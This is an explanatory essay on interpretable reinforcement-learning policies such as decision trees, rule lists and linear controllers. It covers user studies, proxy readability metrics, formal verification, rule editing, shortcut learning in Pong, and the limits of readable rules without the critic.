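In all of these tasks, the policies receive a short list of meaningful measurements that somebody chose in advance, such as joint angles or distances to the edge of a track. A readable policy depends on this preparation more than a network does, because a network can also learn from camera images. The returns in the table don't account for the work of producing these measurements where they don't already exist.

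## What does the readable policy reveal, and what stays hidden?

Whether a readable policy is worth its lower return and extra training depends on what people can learn from reading it. Most of the studies described so far count nodes, rules or parameters, but a small count does not prove that anyone understands the policy.

### A test with readers

In an online questionnaire, Silva and colleagues gave each of 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a hardened decision tree, a hardened rule list and a simplified neural network. Participants worked out which action each policy would take in five states. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7. Silva and colleagues also timed them.

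The participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The test statistic for the times was 26 out of a possible 30 for 15 people and three policies, so the order of the policies from fastest to slowest must have been much the same for most participants.

The comparison favored the network by making it easier to follow. The network had no hidden layers, and Silva and colleagues replaced its weights with simpler ones to spare the participants difficult arithmetic. When participants saw the original weights afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

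However, Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how often the participants predicted the right action, and a reader can be wrong even when they answer quickly and confidently. The study was also small and used one easy task. The participants traced single decisions, so their times don't show whether they could describe what the policy does over a whole episode.

### Running time and program size as substitutes

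Studies with people are expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measurements that need no participants. The time a computer takes to choose an action stands in for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy. These correspond to Lipton's two versions of simulatability.

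Kohler and colleagues distilled existing neural policies for 16 tasks into roughly 40,000 policies, which were linear controllers, small neural networks, ordinary decision trees and oblique trees, whose tests combine several measurements. Before measuring the policies, they rewrote each one as plain Python code that does one calculation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same form but very different sizes had almost the same scores, because software libraries hide much of the computation.

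One of the rewritten policies is a linear controller for mountain car, where x is the car's position and v its velocity:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The program takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, the three actions score −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60 when the car is moving right at v = 0.02, so the program pushes right. At v = −0.02 they score 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both cases the program pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds up the speed it needs to climb out.

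Trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by running time. When it was measured by size, networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters, because the code for a tree contains every branch even though each decision uses only one path. The form with the best balance of return and readability varied by task. A small network was best on lunar lander, and a tree was best on Pong.

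Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict the readability scores from features of the task. The number of state variables was the most important feature, accounting for 81% of the total importance in predicting running time and 36% in predicting size. None of the distilled policies solved the video game Seaquest, which has 180 state variables.

Neither running time nor size in bytes measures how well a person can understand the program. Replacing x and v in the mountain-car program with "car position" and "car velocity" would make it easier to read but larger in bytes. Replacing the nine numbers with random ones would leave the running time and size about the same, but there might no longer be a short description of what the policy does.

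Kohler and colleagues defend the measurements by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built on equations. But agreement on this broad ranking is weak evidence about any particular policy. They also acknowledge the view in survey papers that every belief about interpretability needs testing with users, and that the results depend on who the users are and what they need. The measurements seem most useful for narrowing thousands of policies to a few that people can then test.

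### Proving what a policy will do

Software can also inspect a readable policy, and can sometimes prove statements about every possible state. For example, suppose a cart-pole tree pushes right if the angle is above 0° and the angular velocity is above −0.5, and otherwise pushes left. Software can prove that this tree never pushes left when the pole leans more than 5° to the right and is still turning to the right. The tree has two leaves that push left. One requires an angle of 0° or less and the other an angular velocity of −0.5 or less, so neither can apply here. The proof covers infinitely many states, which no number of test episodes could do.

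Bastani and colleagues proved stronger properties of VIPER trees, including properties that also depend on how the environment responds. One task was a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the program moves a paddle along the bottom to stop it from falling out. The researchers wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The box is 20 units high and the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps give it enough time to travel the full height twice. If the ball returns from every such start, the same argument applies after each return, and the program never loses.

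The proof divides the states into regions where the tree's action and the ball's motion together follow one linear rule. A set of linear inequalities then describes a game in which the ball starts in the upper half and fails to return in time. A solver searches for numbers that satisfy all the inequalities. If there are none, every ball that starts in the upper half returns in time.

The solver found a game that the tree loses, a failure that the tree's perfect reward had not revealed. Bastani and colleagues removed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer, after which the proof succeeded. They changed the game rather than the policy, which an engineer with a real robot may not be able to do.

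The cart-pole proofs rely on approximations. To show that the pole stays close to upright, Bastani and colleagues considered only ten time steps and treated the motion as linear. They also used a Lyapunov function to calculate a region of states from which the system settles at its goal. This function is positive everywhere except at the goal and shrinks along every path, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. They had no equations of motion for the Atari version of Pong, so they checked only robustness, meaning that small changes in the measurements don't change the action.

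The usefulness of a proof of this kind depends on how accurately the equations describe the environment and on which property is chosen. Kohler and colleagues say that designing checks that cover all the risks is an open problem.

A policy can be verified without being readable, because software can check decision trees far larger than people can follow, such as those VIPER produces. Bastani and colleagues report that verification scales far better for trees than for neural networks. Kohler and colleagues caution that verifying trees and verifying networks require very different software, so it is hard to draw conclusions about readability from verification times.

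### Editing a rule

If a task changes slightly, a person may be able to change a readable policy by hand instead of training a new one. Baugh and colleagues demonstrated this with Neural DNF-MT, their differentiable logic model. In their Door Corridor task, the program has to turn right, then open and pass through three doors to reach a goal. It sees a grid of three by three squares and can turn left, turn right, move forward or "toggle", which opens a door directly ahead. One learned policy has three rules:

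- turn right if a₅ and a₈;
- move forward if a₂;
- toggle if a₃.

The symbols stand for conditions that a neural encoder learned to detect in the grid. For example, a₃ means that a closed door is directly ahead.

Baugh and colleagues then changed the task so that the program has to stop in front of the goal and toggle it instead of moving onto it. A neural policy trained on the original task couldn't finish the new one. In the logic policy, they changed the second rule to "move forward if a₂ and not a₁" and added a fourth, "toggle if a₁ and a₁₂ and not a₃". Presumably a₁ is true when the goal is directly ahead. With no further training, the edited policy finished in the fewest possible steps.

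The edited rules can go back into the neural model because each rule corresponds to a node with simple weights. A condition has the value 1 if true and −1 if false. Its weight is 6, or −6 if the rule says "not". An "and" node also has a bias, equal to the largest weight minus the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The new toggle rule has three conditions, so its bias is 6 − 18 = −12. If all three conditions are met, the total is 18 − 12 = 6, which is positive, so the rule applies. If one fails, the total is 6 − 12 = −6, and the rule does not apply. The neural version therefore makes the same decisions as the written rules, and it runs much faster than a logic program. Baugh and colleagues suggest that an edited policy could also be a good starting point for more training, but leave this for future work.

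Translating trained weights back into rules is less reliable, because the weights are rarely exactly 6 or −6 and the procedure has to round them first. In one failed run, an action depended on three nodes with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the node with the smallest weight was positive, and the total was about −1.3, so the action was off. After rounding, all three weights were 6, so one positive node was enough to turn the action on, and the policy selected two actions at once.

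Of 32 training runs on Door Corridor, 26 solved the task, and 25 of those gave a working set of rules. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% for the trained model to 40.8% for the extracted rules. This loss, like the one from hardening soft trees, means that people may read and edit a slightly different policy from the one that training produced.

### A good score for the wrong reason

A policy can earn a high return by relying on a pattern that holds only in training. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an example in the video game Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. A program can play well by watching either one.

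Neural agents scored high in the normal game. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced an action, suggested that the agents had sensible reasons for their moves. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, a neural agent couldn't even catch the ball.

SCoBots divides the decision into steps that people can inspect. It describes the screen as a list of objects, computes relations between them such as distance and speed, and chooses an action from these relations. PPO first trains a small neural network to make this choice. SCoBots then distills the network into a decision tree, which people can inspect in the same way as a tree trained directly against a critic.

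A branch of the tree might contain the rule "if the opponent's paddle is higher than mine, move up". In the normal game, the ball and the opponent might both be at a height of 60 and the program's paddle at 40, so the program correctly moves up. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. In that version, the opponent might stay at 20 while the ball flies to 60, and the program would move down and miss. Someone reading the tree can distinguish this rule from "if the ball is higher than my paddle, move up", which scores from the normal game can't do.

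The readable inputs also make the problem easy to correct. Delfosse and colleagues removed the distance between the two paddles from the relations the policy could use, so it had to rely on the ball.

A reader still has to recognise that a rule is suspicious. Hiding the opponent would expose the problem in any policy, readable or not, but somebody has to think of trying it, and reading the policy suggests which tests are worth running.

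The wildfire policy of Silva and colleagues gives a similar clue. Their best tree never moves a drone south or east, and only checks how far the fires are to the north and west. Silva and colleagues point out that this reflects the simulator, where fires always spread from southeast to northwest. A firefighter could also read the tree as a warning that the policy might fail on a fire that spreads the other way.

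### The policy does not give reasons

As the corridor example showed, a reader can't tell from a policy how much reward a wrong action would lose, because that information is in the value function. Saulières therefore classes readable policies as explanations of a policy as a whole, and separately discusses methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes.

Suppose a driving policy has the rule "if the car ahead is less than 30 metres away, brake", and an engineer wants to reduce the distance to 20 metres. If the rule mainly spares passengers from harder braking later, the critic might estimate a return of 50 for braking and 48 for not braking. If it prevents collisions, the estimates might be 50 and −400. The rule is the same in both cases, so reading it doesn't tell the engineer whether the change would be harmless or dangerous.

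Errors in the critic are hidden in the same way. Suppose that in some group of states one action is worth 12 and another 10, but the critic overestimates the second by 3. Training will favour the worse action, and the leaf that chooses it will look like any other in the finished tree. On cart-pole, a reader may notice that the cart moves the wrong way. With a robot that has 28 state variables and eight motors, most people wouldn't know the right action, so they are unlikely to spot the mistake.

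A reader may also recognise bad behaviour without being able to find its cause. The Taxi task, which Baugh and colleagues also used, penalises trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place. With poor training settings, the program learned never to attempt either, and drove around until it reached the limit of 200 steps. If the policy were readable, a reader would easily see that no rule leads to a pickup. But the rules would not show whether the penalty was too high, the critic underestimated the reward for a completed trip, or the program had completed too few trips to learn from. To find out, an engineer would have to look at the reward function, the critic and the training records.

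### Readable rules with opaque inputs

A rule such as "toggle if there is a closed door ahead" is clear only if the reader knows how the program detects a closed door. A neural network may detect it, as with NUDGE's object detector, and people can't follow how the network reaches its result.

Perception errors also weaken any proof about the rules. Suppose software has proved that a robot's policy never moves it forward when the condition "obstacle ahead" is true. If the neural network that evaluates this condition misses one obstacle in 200, the robot may drive into that obstacle. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't show that the condition is true whenever there is an obstacle.

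Delfosse and colleagues assume that a trained object extractor is already available, and use existing software to supply the positions and other properties of the objects on screen. This is reasonable for studying the later steps of a decision in an Atari game. But a robot with a camera would need a network to find the objects, and a reader of the policy would have to trust that network.

Baugh and colleagues instead train the encoder along with the policy and then search for a short definition of each condition in terms of the squares in view. One possible definition of a₂, the condition for moving forward, is a wall in the top right corner of the view. This definition doesn't check whether the way is clear, but it works in this task because the corridor always has the same layout.

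The definitions are also less certain than the rules. A fixed corridor gives the program only a limited number of different views, so several definitions may fit the encoder's outputs equally well there but disagree elsewhere. The translation back into the neural model also doesn't cover the learned conditions, so a person can change how the rules use a₂ but can't change what the encoder detects by editing a₂'s definition.

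### Clear rules can have unexpected effects

Even when every rule and input is clear, it can be hard to foresee what the policy will do over many steps. For example, a policy for a cart on a frictionless track might have a single rule: push left if the cart is right of the centre, and otherwise push right. At each step, the program chooses a push based on the cart's current position. The position then changes by the current velocity, and the velocity changes by 1 in the direction of the push.

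Under this rule, a cart that starts at position 1 with no velocity swings out to −3 and then to 13, though a reader might expect it to settle near the centre. The program always pushes toward the centre, but the cart has built up speed by the time it gets there, and the push changes direction too late. Although the rule is short, a reader would have to work through about a dozen steps, or know some control theory, to discover this.

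The counterexample in simplified Pong is a real case of the same difficulty. Baugh and colleagues report another from the taxi task, where they distilled a neural policy into logic-based ones. After pruning and rounding, the logic-based policies failed to finish within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states. If such a policy always takes its most probable action and a move leads back to an earlier state, it will repeat the same moves until time runs out. The loop comes from several rules together, so no single rule is necessarily responsible.

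The participants in Silva and colleagues' study could have traced all five of their states correctly and still missed a problem like this. Reading the policy therefore works best alongside simulation or, where the equations of motion are available, a proof that covers many steps.

### The critic does not run after training

There is a strong argument that the hidden critic matters little for predicting what the controller will do, because the critic never controls the robot. Two robots with the same tree will act the same way, even if very different critics trained them. A mistake in the critic can affect the robot only by changing the tree, which people can inspect. A neural policy lacks this protection because people can't read the network that chooses the actions.

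But the reply works only if people can find a bad rule when there is one, and some policies described as interpretable are too large for that. The policy that Vincze and colleagues trained for the Ant has about 2,000 weights, not counting those that seem only to set the training noise. At five seconds per weight, looking at each one once would take nearly three hours.

It also assumes that the actor and critic are separate. In the Door Corridor task they share an encoder, so the critic's training helps determine what the conditions in the rules mean. This influence remains after training because the policy still uses the encoder. Separate encoders would avoid this, though the policy's own encoder would still be opaque.

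Finally, engineers may resume training when the task changes. When Baugh and colleagues changed what the program had to do at the goal, they could reuse the encoder but not the actor or the critic. The old critic would at first rate actions by their value in the old task, so engineers would need to refit it or train a new one, and then check the policy again.

### Using the critic as an explanation

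Engineers usually discard the critic, but they could keep it to help answer questions the policy leaves open. Saulières' survey includes methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes, and one by Rietz and colleagues that combines policies on several levels with reward decomposition, in which the critic estimates a separate value for each part of the reward.

For the braking rule, such a critic might give these estimates:

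| Action | Progress | Comfort | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 55 | −5 | 0 | 50 |
| Don't brake | 60 | 0 | −460 | −400 |

The engineer would now know that the rule is there to prevent collisions, and would be more careful about changing the distance.

But these numbers come from a neural network, and nobody can check them by reading the network. Vincze and colleagues warn that explanations added after training can convince observers that a program acts for the right reasons when it doesn't. An explanation from the critic carries a similar risk, although nobody can mistake it for the policy, which people can still read.

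The policy may also choose an action other than the one the critic values most. In the earlier goal example, a single leaf covered two states where the critic gave different actions the highest value. If that leaf always steps right, it would be false to say that the policy steps right from the right-hand state because that action has the highest value.

An engineer could use such disagreements to look for errors by listing the states where the critic assigns a much higher value to another action than to the one the policy takes. In each of these states, either the policy is losing return, perhaps because it is too small, or the critic is wrong. This requires either Q-values or V with a simulator. The engineer would also need to refit the critic to the finished policy, since a critic trained with a soft tree, for example, estimates the soft tree's returns and not those of the hardened tree.
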